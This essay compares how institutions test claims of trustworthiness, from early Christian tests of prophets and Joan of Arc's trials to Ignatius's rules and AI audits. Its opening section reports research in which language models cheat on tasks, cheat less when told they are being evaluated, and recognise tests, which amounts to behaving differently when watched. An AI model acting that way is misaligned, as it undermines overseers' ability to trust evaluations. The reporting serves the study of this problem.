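# How institutions have tested claims to be trustworthy, from canonization to the certification of AI systems

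## Why claims to be trustworthy are hard to test

Canonization, professional licensing, auditing and the certification of artificial intelligence (AI) systems are ways to decide whether a person, firm or machine deserves trust. The Catholic Church investigates a dead person's life before declaring them a saint. A licensing board examines a physician before she may treat patients. Auditors check a company's accounts for investors who will never see the ledgers. Researchers and governments now propose similar checks on AI companies and the systems they release.

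The claimant is the person, firm or system being judged, and the examiner is whoever gathers and weighs the evidence. The claimant, or the claimant's sponsor, usually gains a good deal from approval (fees, customers, a shrine that draws pilgrims) and often knows roughly what the test will be. By contrast, an engineer who load-tests a bridge is examining something that gains nothing by passing and cannot prepare for the test.

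### Conduct, testimony and behaviour under test

A claimant to trustworthiness claims to have a disposition, a stable tendency to act well even when nobody is watching and acting badly would be to the claimant's advantage. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) applies the word to language models, the AI systems that produce text and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. A model might, for example, have a stable tendency to refuse dangerous requests or to accept correction and shutdown. An examiner has to infer a disposition from the claimant's past conduct, what people say about the claimant, and the claimant's conduct during the test.

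The claimant's own word is almost no evidence, because an honest claimant and a fraud will both say they are trustworthy. Kaplan makes a similar point about AI models: the parameters whose soundness is in doubt (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds) also produce the model's description of itself. Neighbours, patients and colleagues are better witnesses, but they may be the claimant's friends or rivals, and a careful fraud will have shown them only good behaviour.

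Past conduct is harder to fake, especially conduct from before the claimant had any reason to expect a judge. Gambetta and Székely (2014) designed an experiment around this in *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness*. Subjects first played a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the share offered, without knowing that anyone would use the result. The experimenters then told them that other players would see how they had divided the money before deciding whether to trust them, and offered them another round, which those players would also see. Subjects who had been clearly generous or clearly mean declined. Those in between were the most likely to play again, many of them to distinguish themselves from the mean subjects. An examiner who saw only the second round would learn less from it, because some of the generosity was meant to impress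 the other players.

Pretenders copy the signs they know examiners look for, and a sign distinguishes trustworthy people from pretenders only while it is harder for a pretender to produce. A fraud can easily adopt a grave manner and wear a plain coat. Few frauds would think the reward worth twenty years of nursing the poor in an obscure town, but an examiner who must decide this year cannot wait for that evidence.

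Examiners have the most control over evidence from tests of behaviour, but the claimant may know it is a test. The effect of that knowledge is hard to measure in people, because nobody can put the same person through the same temptation twice, once watched and once not. Researchers can do nearly that with AI models. They call the problem evaluation awareness, which *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes as a model conditioning its reasoning or responses on cues that it is being evaluated. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, on a task that invited cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs. When a line added to the instructions stated that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line reduced cheating by the previous model, Fable 5.1, only from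 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic gave early versions to Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden bad aims. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests, but it declined to issue a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the same model mentioned evaluation in only 2.3% of interactions, but when asked which of two conversations was a test, it answered correctly 80% of the time. A model that doesn't mention a test may therefore still have recognised it. Meta's model Muse Spark named Apollo in its written reasoning, according to a 2026 forum post, *where we are on evaluation awareness*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow,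 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone within months from having almost none of this ability to nearly matching American ones.

It is less clear how much all this distorts a verdict. Anthropic's auditors, reading the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, linked the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of which way the choices shifted, or how far. They need not shift in the claimant's favour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose shifted its results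 substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other. A claimant that misjudges what the examiner is looking for can fail a test of something it does well in ordinary use.

### False acceptance and false rejection

An examiner can therefore accept a claimant who does not deserve trust (a false acceptance) or reject one who does (a false rejection). Sah and Stiglitz (1986) started from the same two errors in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, which studies how organisations choose projects. They argued that the arrangement of the judges matters as well as their skill, because the arrangement determines how individual mistakes combine.

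When few claimants are genuine, even a fairly accurate test can pass more false claimants than genuine ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claimants are genuine, and a test passes 90% of the genuine claimants and 10% of the others. The test judges 90% of all claimants correctly, but it passes 45 genuine claimants and 95 false ones, so only 32% of those who pass are genuine. If half of the 1,000 were genuine, 90% of those who passed the same test would be genuine.

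If a second examiner tests the 140 who passed for the same quality, with the same accuracy and independently of the first, an average of 40.5 genuine claimants and 9.5 others will pass again. Genuine claimants then make up 81% of the 50 who have passed both tests. The odds that a claimant is genuine start at 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A genuine claimant is nine times as likely to pass as a pretender (90% against 10%), so each independent pass multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 19 after one test and 81 to 19 after two. But the second test also raises the average number of genuine claimants wrongly rejected from 5 to 9.5 out of 50.

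This result depends on the second examiner judging independently, which means that a pretender who got past the first examiner has no better chance with the second than any other pretender would. If the second examiner just reads the first one's report and signs it, the same 140 pass and the share stays at 32%. The share also stays at 32% if the claimant's sponsor picked the second examiner because she would agree with the first. The table adds some intermediate and worse cases.

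| Procedure | Genuine who pass (of 50) | Others who pass (of 950) | Genuine share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two independent tests, both required | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Second examiner repeats the first | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Second examiner copies half the time, looks afresh half the time | 42.75 | 52.25 | 45% |
| Two independent tests, either one enough | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22% |
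| One test, for which pretenders have prepared so well that half pass | 45 | 475 | 9% |

The fifth row covers claimants who can go to another examiner after a refusal. Sah and Stiglitz use the term "polyarchy" for an organisation in which any of several judges can approve a project alone. The row shows that such a system rejects very few genuine claimants but accepts many others. The last row shows the threat from evaluation awareness and from any advance knowledge of the examiner's questions.

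Two honest examiners who have never met can still fall well short of 81%, because they may rely on the same forged letter. Pretenders also differ in skill, so those who fooled the first examiner are likely to be the ones best at fooling anyone. Examiners who use different methods are more likely to make different mistakes, which is a reason to combine methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring of models in training and use, and audits by people trying to provoke bad behaviour.

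Adding more examiners has its limits. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh the gain from more extensive evaluation against its cost. Sah (1991) cites an engineering theorem that unreliable components can make up a completely reliable system, but this requires infinitely many components, and the cost would therefore be infinite too.

An institution rarely knows its own figures for such a table, because it would have to know which claimants were genuine, and if it knew that, it would not need the test.

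### Capture

A procedure is captured when it serves those it examines, or their sponsors, instead of the public that relies on it. Capture is easy to allege, but a long list of unworthy people with certificates does not by itself show it. In the example above, two-thirds of the passes were wrong even though the examiner was honest and fairly accurate.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that scholars and journalists are far too quick to conclude that government regulators have been captured. By their definition, a regulator is captured only if the regulated industry has itself turned regulation away from the public interest, repeatedly and on purpose. They say anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others could dispute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this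 and did enough to have caused a good part of the move. Showing that an industry profits from a rule is not enough, because the profit could be a coincidence or a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. In a much-quoted letter of 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new federal railroad commission, because the commission would come round to the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss apply their standard to the letter and conclude that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter predicted.

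The standard is strict, and they concede that it may lead them to miss real cases. It is even harder to meet for older institutions, because archives seldom record people's intentions. Records of the procedure usually do survive, and from them a historian can at least tell whether the people under examination had the means to influence it.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but still leave the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely. Suppose the single examiner in the example also passes another 50 pretenders with influential friends. Then 45 of 190 passes are genuine, or 24%, still more than the 5% among all claimants. This capture is weak if the public treats a pass as modest evidence. But if people take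 a pass as proof and stop checking for themselves, they may be worse off than with no examiner.

A captured procedure can also lead to too many refusals. Licensed practitioners gain when their board turns away competent newcomers, which is one of economists' long-standing complaints about licensing.

### Argument before a judge, or a common inquiry

Institutions have organised the examination of such claims in two main ways. In an adversarial procedure, two parties argue opposite sides before a judge. In a collaborative inquiry, everyone involved, including those who want the claimant to succeed, must work together to establish the truth, and the examiner reports the findings. The Catholic Church used the adversarial form for several centuries to examine candidates for sainthood, with an official, the devil's advocate, whose duty was to raise objections to every candidate.

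The argument for appointing an opponent is that it makes someone responsible for looking for evidence against the claimant. Such evidence is often hard to find and unwelcome to those who hear it, and in a joint inquiry no particular person has failed if nobody looks. The argument for collaboration is that the claimant's side holds most of the documents and knows most of the witnesses, and will share more with a colleague than with a prosecutor. Opponents are also slow and expensive, and when they object to every claimant out of duty, the judge has little way to tell which objections to take seriously.

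In the example, an opponent helps by lowering the 10% pass rate for pretenders, but may also lower the 90% pass rate for trustworthy claimants. How much an opponent helps depends on where the opponent's evidence comes from. An opponent who can only comment on a file that the claimant's sponsors compiled will share the file's errors, and so adds little more than the examiner who copies.

### Saints, physicians and machines

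Saints, physicians and AI systems have very little in common as claimants, but the people who rely on verdicts about them are in much the same position. They cannot inspect the disposition they depend on, someone gains if they believe in it, and they leave the checking to an institution.

The differences affect which remedies are available. A candidate for sainthood is dead and can't prepare for the examination or relapse after it, though the candidate's supporters can prepare a great deal. A physician who passes at twenty-five may be dangerous by sixty. An AI system can change within weeks, because its developer updates it or a customer trains it further, and its behaviour may depend on a setting the examiner never changed. For example, Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked no worse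 than those of a model trained on sound advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With the reasoning switched off, the same model's answers worsened steadily as the harmful share rose.

A physician is also one person, whereas a model runs in many copies at once, so wrongly accepting a model as trustworthy affects all its users. But copies also let an examiner ask far more questions than a human candidate would tolerate. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 4.6 drew on about 100,000 queries, and the company still warned that the audit was bound to miss some very rare failures, because the public uses the model so much more.

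Seven features of a procedure affect how easily claimants and their sponsors can bend it, and they can be traced from the early Church to the present:

- Who chooses the examiner. A claimant with a free choice can look for one who will agree.
- Who pays. An examiner who lives on claimants' fees loses income by refusing them, the usual complaint about auditors paid by their clients.
- Whether anyone has the duty to argue against the claimant, and whether that person can call witnesses or sees only the sponsor's file.
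- Who bears the burden of proof. When the evidence is evenly balanced, this alone decides whether the institution risks a false acceptance or a false rejection.
- Whether someone independent repeats the checks unannounced. Such a back-check can expose a claimant who behaves well by appointment, and an examiner who never made the visit.
- How long the institution waits. Enthusiasm cools and hostile witnesses find their courage, but witnesses also die.
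- Whether the institution can withdraw its approval, and whether anybody keeps looking for reasons to. For a claimant who can still change, a verdict without this is a statement about the day of the test.

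## Testing prophets and visionaries, from the first century to 1456

Early Christians expected God to keep speaking through living people, but they also expected impostors. The First Letter of John tells its readers, "Believe not every spirit, but try the spirits whether they are of God" (4:1). It says that a spirit from God acknowledges that Jesus Christ came in the flesh. This doctrinal test could expose heretics who were honest about their beliefs, but a fraud could pass it by professing the right doctrine.

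The tests in chapter 11 of the Didache, a church manual from around the end of the first century, are harder to pass with words alone. They apply to prophets and to "apostles", which here means travelling evangelists, according to the notes to Bibliothek der Kirchenväter's *The Teaching of the Twelve Apostles*. In Kirsopp Lake's translation of the *Didache* (1912), an apostle may stay one day, or two if he needs to, but if he stays three he is a false prophet. He may take bread for the journey to his next lodging, but if he asks for money he is false. A prophet who orders a meal while speaking in a spirit (under inspiration) must not eat it. A prophet who doesn't practise what he teaches is false, even if the teaching is sound.

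Most of these rules forbid what a sponger would want. A fraud who obeyed them and left on the second morning with a loaf would pass the test but gain almost nothing. The congregation that fed a visiting prophet also judged him, and he could neither choose nor pay his examiners. But the rules would not stop a man who wanted followers more than food, or a sincere prophet who was wrong about the source of his message. They also left a gap for anyone who begged on behalf of the poor, because the author told congregations not to judge a prophet for that.

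The author also forbade them to test a prophet while he was speaking in a spirit, a sin that "shall not be forgiven". They therefore had to judge him by how he behaved before and afterwards. Believers who took the warning seriously would put up with a good many doubtful speakers rather than risk silencing a real prophet.

Bishops took over most of the prophets' functions during the second century. *Concepts of Prophecy in the Middle Ages* (Constant, 2016) traces much of the Church's later suspicion of prophets to the Montanists, a movement that from about 156 claimed a revelation superseding even the teachings of Christ. New prophets attracted wide notice in the twelfth century, and in 1199 Pope Innocent III wrote in a letter that people who claimed God had sent them to preach had to prove it with a miracle or a special testimony from Scripture. According to *The Discernment of Spirits* (Anderson,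 2011), this rule passed into canon law, the Church's legal system, in the 1230s.

### The Paris theologians

Between 1378 and 1417 rival popes, one in Rome and one in Avignon, divided Western Europe, and from 1409 there was a third. Visionaries had contributed to the split. Bridget of Sweden, Catherine of Siena and Pedro of Aragon had all told popes that God wanted them to leave Avignon and return to Rome. Gregory XI did return, but he died soon afterwards, and the election of his successor was disputed. More prophets then said which pope was the true one and when the schism would end.

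Three theologians of the University of Paris tried to give the Church a method for judging prophets and visionaries. In *How to Deal with the Restless Dead?*, Edwards credits Heinrich of Langenstein with the first treatise devoted to the discernment of spirits, the practice of judging whether an inspiration comes from God, the devil or the person's own mind. Heinrich wrote it in about 1383. Pierre d'Ailly wrote two works called *On False Prophets*, the first before 1395 and the second in about 1410 to 1413. Jean Gerson, who studied under both men and became the university's chancellor, returned to the subject repeatedly over almost thirty years.

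Langenstein looked at the content of a vision and the feelings it produced. Scorpions and serpents suggested an evil spirit, while doves and sunlight suggested a good one. He thought an evil spirit first soothed and then terrified, while the Holy Spirit first caused fear and then sweetness and humility. Ignatius of Loyola later built his rules on feelings of this kind. D'Ailly looked for greed, guesswork and falsehood. But Constant shows that both men repeatedly undermined their own tests. D'Ailly conceded that some true prophets in Scripture were immoral, and that demons can counterfeit miracles and predict accurately. For difficult cases, Langenstein recommended waiting to see how things turned out. He claimed to have met a monk named Wilhelm, reputed to be holy, who predicted dates for the end of the schism and went mad as one after another passed.

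Gerson wrote *On Distinguishing True Visions from False* in 1401 as a guide for his brother, a monk. He compared the examiner to a moneychanger testing a coin for weight, flexibility, durability, form and colour. In a visionary, these stood for humility, willingness to take advice, patience in adversity, truthfulness and a love of God free from lust. He had tried the method on a woman of Arras famous for her fasts, which alternated with bouts of overeating. Gerson questioned her and decided, partly because she had refused a pastor's advice, that she fasted out of pride. At about this time, a monk sent him the story of Ermine of Reims. He cautiously approved of her, but by 1423 he was writing that he had nearly let himself be deceived.

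In *On the Testing of Spirits* (1415) Gerson reduced the examination to six questions:

- Who has had the revelation?
- What does it mean?
- Why is it said to have happened?
- To whom did the visionary go for advice?
- What manner of life does the visionary lead?
- From where does the revelation come?

An examiner can gather evidence on the first five, but the last is what the examination was meant to find out. Gerson wrote that no "general and infallible rule or art" could settle a particular case, or that human ability could scarcely manage it, and that the examiner needed a gift from the Holy Spirit. Constant argues that this only moves the difficulty, because the Church, which could not verify a visionary's private experience of God, now had to verify the examiner's.

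Gerson's third treatise, *On the Examination of Doctrines* (1423), is largely about who has the right to judge. The notes to *Doctrine and Discipline in the Church of Jean Gerson* (1990) give his order: a general council of the Church, whose judgment is final, then the pope, then each bishop or other prelate within his own territory, then qualified theologians, then anyone learned enough in Scripture, and finally anyone with the gift of discernment. Gerson had called that gift indispensable in 1415, but he now ranked it last. He allowed that an unauthorised person might know Scripture so well that people should sometimes believe that person over the pope.

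### Bridget of Sweden and the suspicion of women

Bridget's case prompted Gerson's 1415 treatise, *On the Testing of Spirits*. The Roman pope had declared her a saint in 1391, but much of Europe did not recognise him, so her supporters asked for confirmation from the Council of Constance, which was meeting to end the schism. Gerson presented the treatise to the council. He distrusted how often and how familiarly Jesus, Mary and the saints were supposed to have spoken to her. But many people already believed in her revelations, and one branch of the Church had already canonized her, a decision the rest could not comfortably reverse whatever an examiner found. Gerson therefore did not ask the council to condemn the revelations, only to give them no further approval.

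Gerson had a political interest in the case. France had supported Avignon, and accepting Bridget as a saint meant conceding something to the Roman side, because she had called the pope back to Rome. Constant finds that scholars' judgments of the schism's prophets often divided by allegiance. When a commission considered Pedro of Aragon's revelations in 1380, supporters of the Avignon pope suggested that demons might have deceived Pedro, though they put it politely because he was a royal kinsman. Gerson had approved Ermine of Reims, who prophesied in favour of Avignon, and he turned against her only after the schism was over. Langenstein is a possible exception, since he backed the Roman pope but advised against canonizing Bridget. He also advised against a candidate from the Avignon side, however, so he may just have been proposing a compromise.

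The criteria themselves disadvantaged women. In 1423 Gerson wrote that all teaching by women was suspect until someone else had examined it, and much more so than teaching by men, because women were too easily led astray and too likely to lead others astray. The right answer to the question about advice was an educated clergyman, and humility meant, among other things, accepting what he said. A woman's disagreement with her examiner about her own visions therefore counted as evidence that they were false.

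Historians disagree about how far these tests were meant to control women. Dyan Elliott argues that university theologians took up discernment partly to control female piety they found suspect. Nancy Caciola also puts women at the centre of the debate and calls Bridget its first test case, but according to Anderson she rejects the simple story that clergymen used guidelines to keep visionary women in their place. Anderson thinks the quarrel was about authority. Theologians had argued in much the same terms over male Franciscan visionaries in the thirteenth century, and until the fifteenth many writers on discernment had visions themselves or were reputed to. Anderson thinks scholars see a debate about women because they start with the decades in which it became one. But she holds Gerson responsible for introducing wholesale condemnations of female visionaries, and says he did so while arguing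 against Bridget.

Voaden (1994), in *God's Words, Women's Voices*, reads the doctrine as a restriction that a woman could also learn to use. Bridget had expert help from her spiritual director, Alfonso of Jaén, who edited her revelations and attached his own treatise on how to recognise a true visionary. Voaden finds that the revelations closely matched the treatise's criteria. The English visionary Margery Kempe knew the conventions less well and followed them inconsistently, which Voaden thinks is why her contemporaries could not agree about her.

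The women who gained authority in this way did so on terms set by the clergy, so Voaden's evidence is compatible with a good deal of clerical control. Bridget's case also shows how much an adviser who knew the criteria could help a candidate prepare for them.

### Joan of Arc, 1429 to 1456

Joan of Arc had no such adviser when she arrived at the French court in March 1429. She was a peasant of about seventeen who said God had sent her to defeat the English. The English and their Burgundian allies held Paris and much of northern France. Charles, the uncrowned heir of the French royal house, sought advice from Jacques Gelu, the archbishop of Embrun. Gelu warned him that France would look foolish if it backed a false prophet, but would be refusing God's help if it turned away a true one.

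About eighteen theologians and jurists, with Charles's chancellor presiding, questioned Joan at Poitiers for three weeks. Their detailed record is lost, but the *Conclusion of the Theologians at Poitiers* survives. They applied two tests, an inquiry into her life and a sign from God. For the inquiry, they relied on the six weeks in which Charles had kept her near him and let clergy, soldiers, wives and widows talk to her. Nobody had found any evil in her. She had not given a sign, but said she would give one at Orléans, which the English were besieging, and nowhere else. The examiners advised Charles to send her there with his soldiers.

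This approval was provisional and depended on a test that would soon produce a result. But Joan had chosen the test herself, and an army would help her pass it. The document also opens with the "necessity" of the king and his kingdom as a reason not to reject her, which is not evidence about Joan.

The siege ended in May, and Gelu dropped his doubts. Gerson apparently did too. Hobbins (2024) dates his tract in Joan's favour to 14 May. Gerson claimed only that her mission was probably from God. He argued that she had done nothing improper and had made the king and his army more devout. He added that if she failed later, God might have withdrawn his help for reasons of his own. By that reasoning, failure could not refute her mission, even though success could confirm it. His support for Joan after his attack on Bridget looks political, though she had none of the ecstasies and extreme fasts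 that he had objected to in other women.

Burgundian soldiers captured Joan of Arc on 23 May 1430. Within three days the University of Paris, by then firmly on the English side, had drafted a demand for her surrender in the Inquisition's name. Pierre Cauchon, the bishop of Beauvais, whom the French advance had driven from his diocese, offered her captors up to 10,000 francs on the English king's behalf and became her chief judge. The trial record, which Barrett (1932) translated in *The Trial of Jeanne d'Arc*, includes a letter of 3 January 1431 in the name of Henry VI, the nine-year-old king of England. He handed Joan over to Cauchon for trial but stated his intention to take her back into English custody if the court did not convict her.

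Cauchon's court appointed a promoter to prosecute Joan, and she faced its questions without counsel. It drew up seventy charges, cut them to twelve and sent those to the University of Paris for an expert opinion. The university, which had pressed for the trial since her capture and scolded Cauchon for slowness, found against her. Pierre Champion, in an essay printed with Barrett's translation, observes that many of the other judges had only to repeat the university's opinion. Their dozens of signatures therefore added little to it. Joan recanted in late May, withdrew the recantation within days, and was burned at the stake on 30 May.

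Joan of Arc's judges and defenders agreed on many of the facts. The table compares the arguments for and against her, all of which appear in Constant's account. Her defenders include Elie de Bourdeilles, a bishop consulted for her later retrial. The arguments against her come from her judges and from a Burgundian cleric who argued against her before her capture.

| Fact | In her favour | Against her |
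|---|---|---|
| She wore men's clothes | Gelu: dress should fit the task, and God had given her a soldier's | The cleric: canon law forbids it, so God cannot have sent her |
| She won at Orléans | Many French writers: this was the promised sign | The cleric: it proved nothing, and her larger promises were false |
| Crowds honoured her | French writers: they recognised her holiness | The cleric: she encouraged idolatry |
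| She described her voices as saints with bodies | Bourdeilles: people can perceive angels only in bodily form | The Rouen judges: they were demons in disguise |

Joan's lack of training partly explains the last row. At first she said only that her voice came from God. Under repeated questioning at Rouen, she named saints and described seeing and touching them, apparently unaware that theologians ranked visions by how physical they were. Bridget and Catherine had known how to answer such questions. Joan also testified that her first voice had frightened her and that the fear had turned to comfort, which was a sign of a good spirit under Langenstein's rule. The Rouen court condemned her anyway, though Bourdeilles later counted this testimony in her favour.

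Charles, whom Joan had led to his coronation, retook Rouen in 1449 and opened an inquiry into her trial the next year because he did not want to owe his crown to a convicted heretic. Pope Calixtus III authorised a retrial in 1455, and in July 1456 the court annulled the verdict because of faults in the Rouen proceedings, without ruling on whether God had sent her. The Church did not make her a saint until 1920. Guillaume du Désert, one of the Rouen judges, testified at the retrial that if she had taken the English side "she would not have been treated like that". He may well have been right, but he was testifying under Charles, who stood to benefit from that answer.

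Each of the three outcomes suited the king who controlled the city where the examiners sat. The examiners' training cannot explain this, because men from the University of Paris argued on both sides. The criteria were loose enough to support either conclusion, and whoever convened the examiners could predict which one they would reach.

The examiners may still have been sincere. Constant, following the historian Deborah Fraioli, argues that they took the doctrine of discernment seriously, and points out that the French were wary of Joan until Orléans. The courts also had different evidence. The examiners at Poitiers were judging a blameless girl who had made a promise. The judges at Rouen knew that her attack on Paris had failed and that she had been taken prisoner, and they had months of her testimony. Even an honest examiner's politics affected how likely her claim seemed to him before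 he heard it. The Burgundian cleric believed that England had a just title to the land it held, so he thought God would be acting unjustly by sending Joan to take it away. Carpenter and Moss want evidence of intent before anyone alleges that an institution was captured, and by that standard Henry's letter is the strongest document in the case. It proves that the English government would not accept an acquittal, but not that the government told the judges what to find.

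The opposite verdicts on Joan cannot show which side was wrong, because no examiners without a stake in the war ever questioned her. On 24 May 1431 she asked for the pope to judge her case, and the court replied that he was too far away. Champion doubts that an appeal would have helped her. Eugene IV had been pope for less than three months, and the University of Paris was leading the movement to put councils above popes.

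## Ignatius's rules and the trials for feigned holiness, 1522 to 1750

Ignatius of Loyola, a Basque soldier who later founded the Jesuit order, worked out a way to test inspirations privately. Joan of Arc's examiners had answered to kings, but his method needed no court. The person who had the inspiration watched his or her own feelings over several weeks and reported them to a guide. Ignatius began writing the method down in 1522, and it became a manual for a retreat of about thirty days. Elder Mullan translated the manual as *The Spiritual Exercises of St. Ignatius of Loyola* (1914). Jesuits call the person making the retreat the exercitant and the guide the director. The exercitant meditates first on his or her sins and then on the life, death and resurrection of Christ. The retreat leads to a decision about how to live, such as whether to enter a religious order, so the exercitant needs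 to know whether an attraction to one choice comes from God.

Ignatius believed that some thoughts are a person's own and that others come from outside, from a good spirit or an evil one. His rules for telling them apart, fourteen for beginners and eight for more advanced people, fill paragraphs 313 to 336 of modern editions of the *Spiritual Exercises*. In a modern commentary, the Jesuit Institute suggests that psychologists would trace the outside thoughts to the unconscious instead. Most of the rules work the same way on either view.

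### Consolation and desolation

Ignatius used "consolation" to mean any inner movement that fills a person with love of God, any increase in faith, hope and charity, and any joy that draws the soul to heavenly things and leaves it at peace. Desolation, the opposite, is darkness, restlessness, a pull towards low things, and a lazy, hopeless sadness in which God seems far away. Consolation can be painful, as when someone weeps over his sins out of love for God.

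Heinrich of Langenstein had thought that an evil spirit soothes any victim first and frightens them later, but Ignatius held that the meaning of a feeling depends on whether the person is already moving toward God or away from him.

| | In someone going from one grave sin to the next | In someone growing in God's service |
|---|---|---|
| Good spirit | Stings the conscience | Gives courage, consolation and quiet |
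| Evil spirit | Suggests pleasures | Saddens, disquiets and raises obstacles |

Ignatius explained that a spirit enters a soul like itself quietly, as if through the open door of its own house, but enters an unlike soul noisily. By this reasoning, a man who lives by fraud and lies awake uneasy should listen to the unease, while a novice who has given away a fortune and feels the same unease about her vows should distrust it.

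An examiner who interprets a feeling this way must already have decided whether the person's life is getting better or worse. Much of the dispute over a visionary is about that question, and Joan's judges at Rouen and her defenders at the retrial would have answered it differently. Ignatius could largely avoid the difficulty because the people doing his exercises had volunteered for a month of prayer and had just spent days going over their sins.

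Ignatius wrote that people should not change a decision during desolation, because the evil spirit is then giving the advice. Someone doing the exercises should keep to earlier resolutions, pray more, and stay at each exercise a little longer than the appointed hour. Consolation can lead to hasty vows, so the director should hold back anyone who wants to make one while feeling fervent, especially someone of unsteady character.

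The thirteenth beginners' rule warns against secrecy. Ignatius compared the evil spirit to a seducer who begs a girl not to tell her father what he has said. Once she tells, he knows that his plan will fail. An exercitant who feels an urge to hide a thought should take it to a good confessor, or to someone else who knows the evil spirit's tricks. The director must be told faithfully about the thoughts and feelings that come during the retreat, but does not need to pry into the exercitant's sins. If an exercitant reports no consolation or desolation, the director should ask in detail whether he is doing the exercises properly and at the set times.

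### Deceptions that begin with good thoughts

Beginners usually face open temptations, such as fear of hardship or of what people will say. Ignatius told directors not to teach beginners the eight advanced rules, which would be too subtle for them and do them harm. Those rules are for people the enemy can no longer frighten off and instead tempts with things that look good.

The central difficulty is in the third advanced rule. A consolation that has a cause, meaning an earlier perception or thought that could have produced it, may come from either the good or the evil spirit. As with the thousand claimants discussed earlier, a sign that both spirits produce equally often doesn't change the odds that the spirit is good, so the person doing the exercises has to look at what comes after the feeling.

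Under rule 5, a person examines the whole course of his thoughts. If the beginning, middle and end are all good, the thoughts come from the good spirit. They come from the evil spirit if they end in something bad, distracting or "less good" than what he had planned, or if they leave him weaker or rob him of his peace. Someone who intended to nurse the sick and ends up planning a book about nursing may have committed no sin, but he should still be suspicious. To apply the rule, he must remember accurately what he first intended.

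Under rule 6, a person who has caught a deception by its "serpent's tail" goes back over his thoughts from the start to see how each good one led him a little further down, so that he will recognise the pattern sooner next time. But he can learn this way only from the deceptions he catches, which will not include the most skilful ones.

Ignatius made one exception to the rule about causes. He held that God alone can give consolation without any preceding cause, and that such a consolation contains no deceit. But someone making the Exercises can report only that he noticed no cause, and he may have missed one. Even for a consolation without cause, rule 8 requires him to distinguish the consolation itself from the warm feeling that follows. Plans he forms during that later period may come from his own habits and reasoning, or from the good or the evil spirit, so he must examine them before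 trusting them. A visionary could therefore have received a real consolation from God and still drawn false conclusions from it.

### The letter to Teresa Rejadell

Teresa Rejadell, a Benedictine nun in Barcelona, asked Ignatius for guidance, and he replied from Venice on 18 June 1536. *Ignatius on the Discernment of Spirits (1536)*, his letter to her, shows how he reasoned about a real person. A companion named Cáceres had told him most of what he knew of her troubles. Ignatius wrote that he would have preferred to hear it from her, because nobody can explain a person's sufferings as well as the sufferer.

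Rejadell had called herself a poor nun and written, "I think I desire to serve Christ our Lord." Ignatius picked out the words "I think". He told her that the enemy first tries to scare God's servants with the hardships ahead, then flatters them about their holiness. If they resist the flattery by humbling themselves, the enemy turns their humility against them by persuading them that mentioning any gift from God would be boasting. After that, he can more easily persuade them, in a period of desolation, that God has abandoned them and that everything they have done is worthless.

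The case fits Ignatius's rules well, though he did not cite them by number. The sequence begins with humility, which is good, continues with silence about God's gifts, which looks good, and ends in discouragement and fear. By rule 5, the evil spirit is therefore behind it. Retracing the steps, as in rule 6, shows where it went wrong. Rejadell was right to think that her desire to serve God was not her own achievement, but that was no reason to hesitate to say she had it. Ignatius advised her to say that the Lord gave her the desire, which credits God and still admits that she has it.

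Later in the letter he warned her of the danger that rule 8 addresses. While a soul is still full of joy after a real consolation, the enemy gets it to add something to what God has given. A nun might come from prayer certain of God's love and resolve by supper to double her fasts. She should keep the certainty but judge the fasts separately, because they might be foolish.

Ignatius also gave Rejadell a test that did not depend on her feelings. Anything from God would agree with the commandments, the Church's precepts and obedience to her superiors. The test would stop many rash plans, but also any inspiration that her superiors disliked, much as a woman's disagreement with her examiner counted against her under Gerson's questions.

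The diagnosis was plausible, but nobody could check it. "I think I desire to serve" might have been the ordinary modesty of a nun writing to a man she admired. If his advice cheered her, the reason could have been that his theory was right or just that she was comforted by a kind letter.

The Exercises as a whole have the same weakness. The exercitant is both the claimant and the only witness to the feelings. The rules can be very useful to an honest person who may be mistaken, but a fraud can simply describe tears and peace. The director explains what the signs mean during the retreat, which may influence what the exercitant reports. Ignatius saw part of this problem and told directors not to urge an exercitant towards poverty, a vow or any particular way of life, but to stand in the middle "like a balance". Nobody else was present to see whether they did, and a Jesuit director might gain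 a recruit for his order. There is also no record of outcomes that would show how often exercitants and their directors judged correctly.

### Ignatius under examination

Spanish churchmen examined Ignatius himself in 1527, when he was a student with no theological training who gave the Exercises to anyone willing. He told the story in the chapter of his autobiography titled *The Prisons at Alcala and Salamanca*, available in the online library CCEL. One inquiry at Alcalá ended without a summons, but four months later an officer took him to prison, where he waited seventeen days to learn why. A mother and daughter of high rank, who often came to him for instruction, had set off alone and on foot to beg their way to a shrine at Jaén. Their guardian blamed Ignatius, who said he had advised against the journey.

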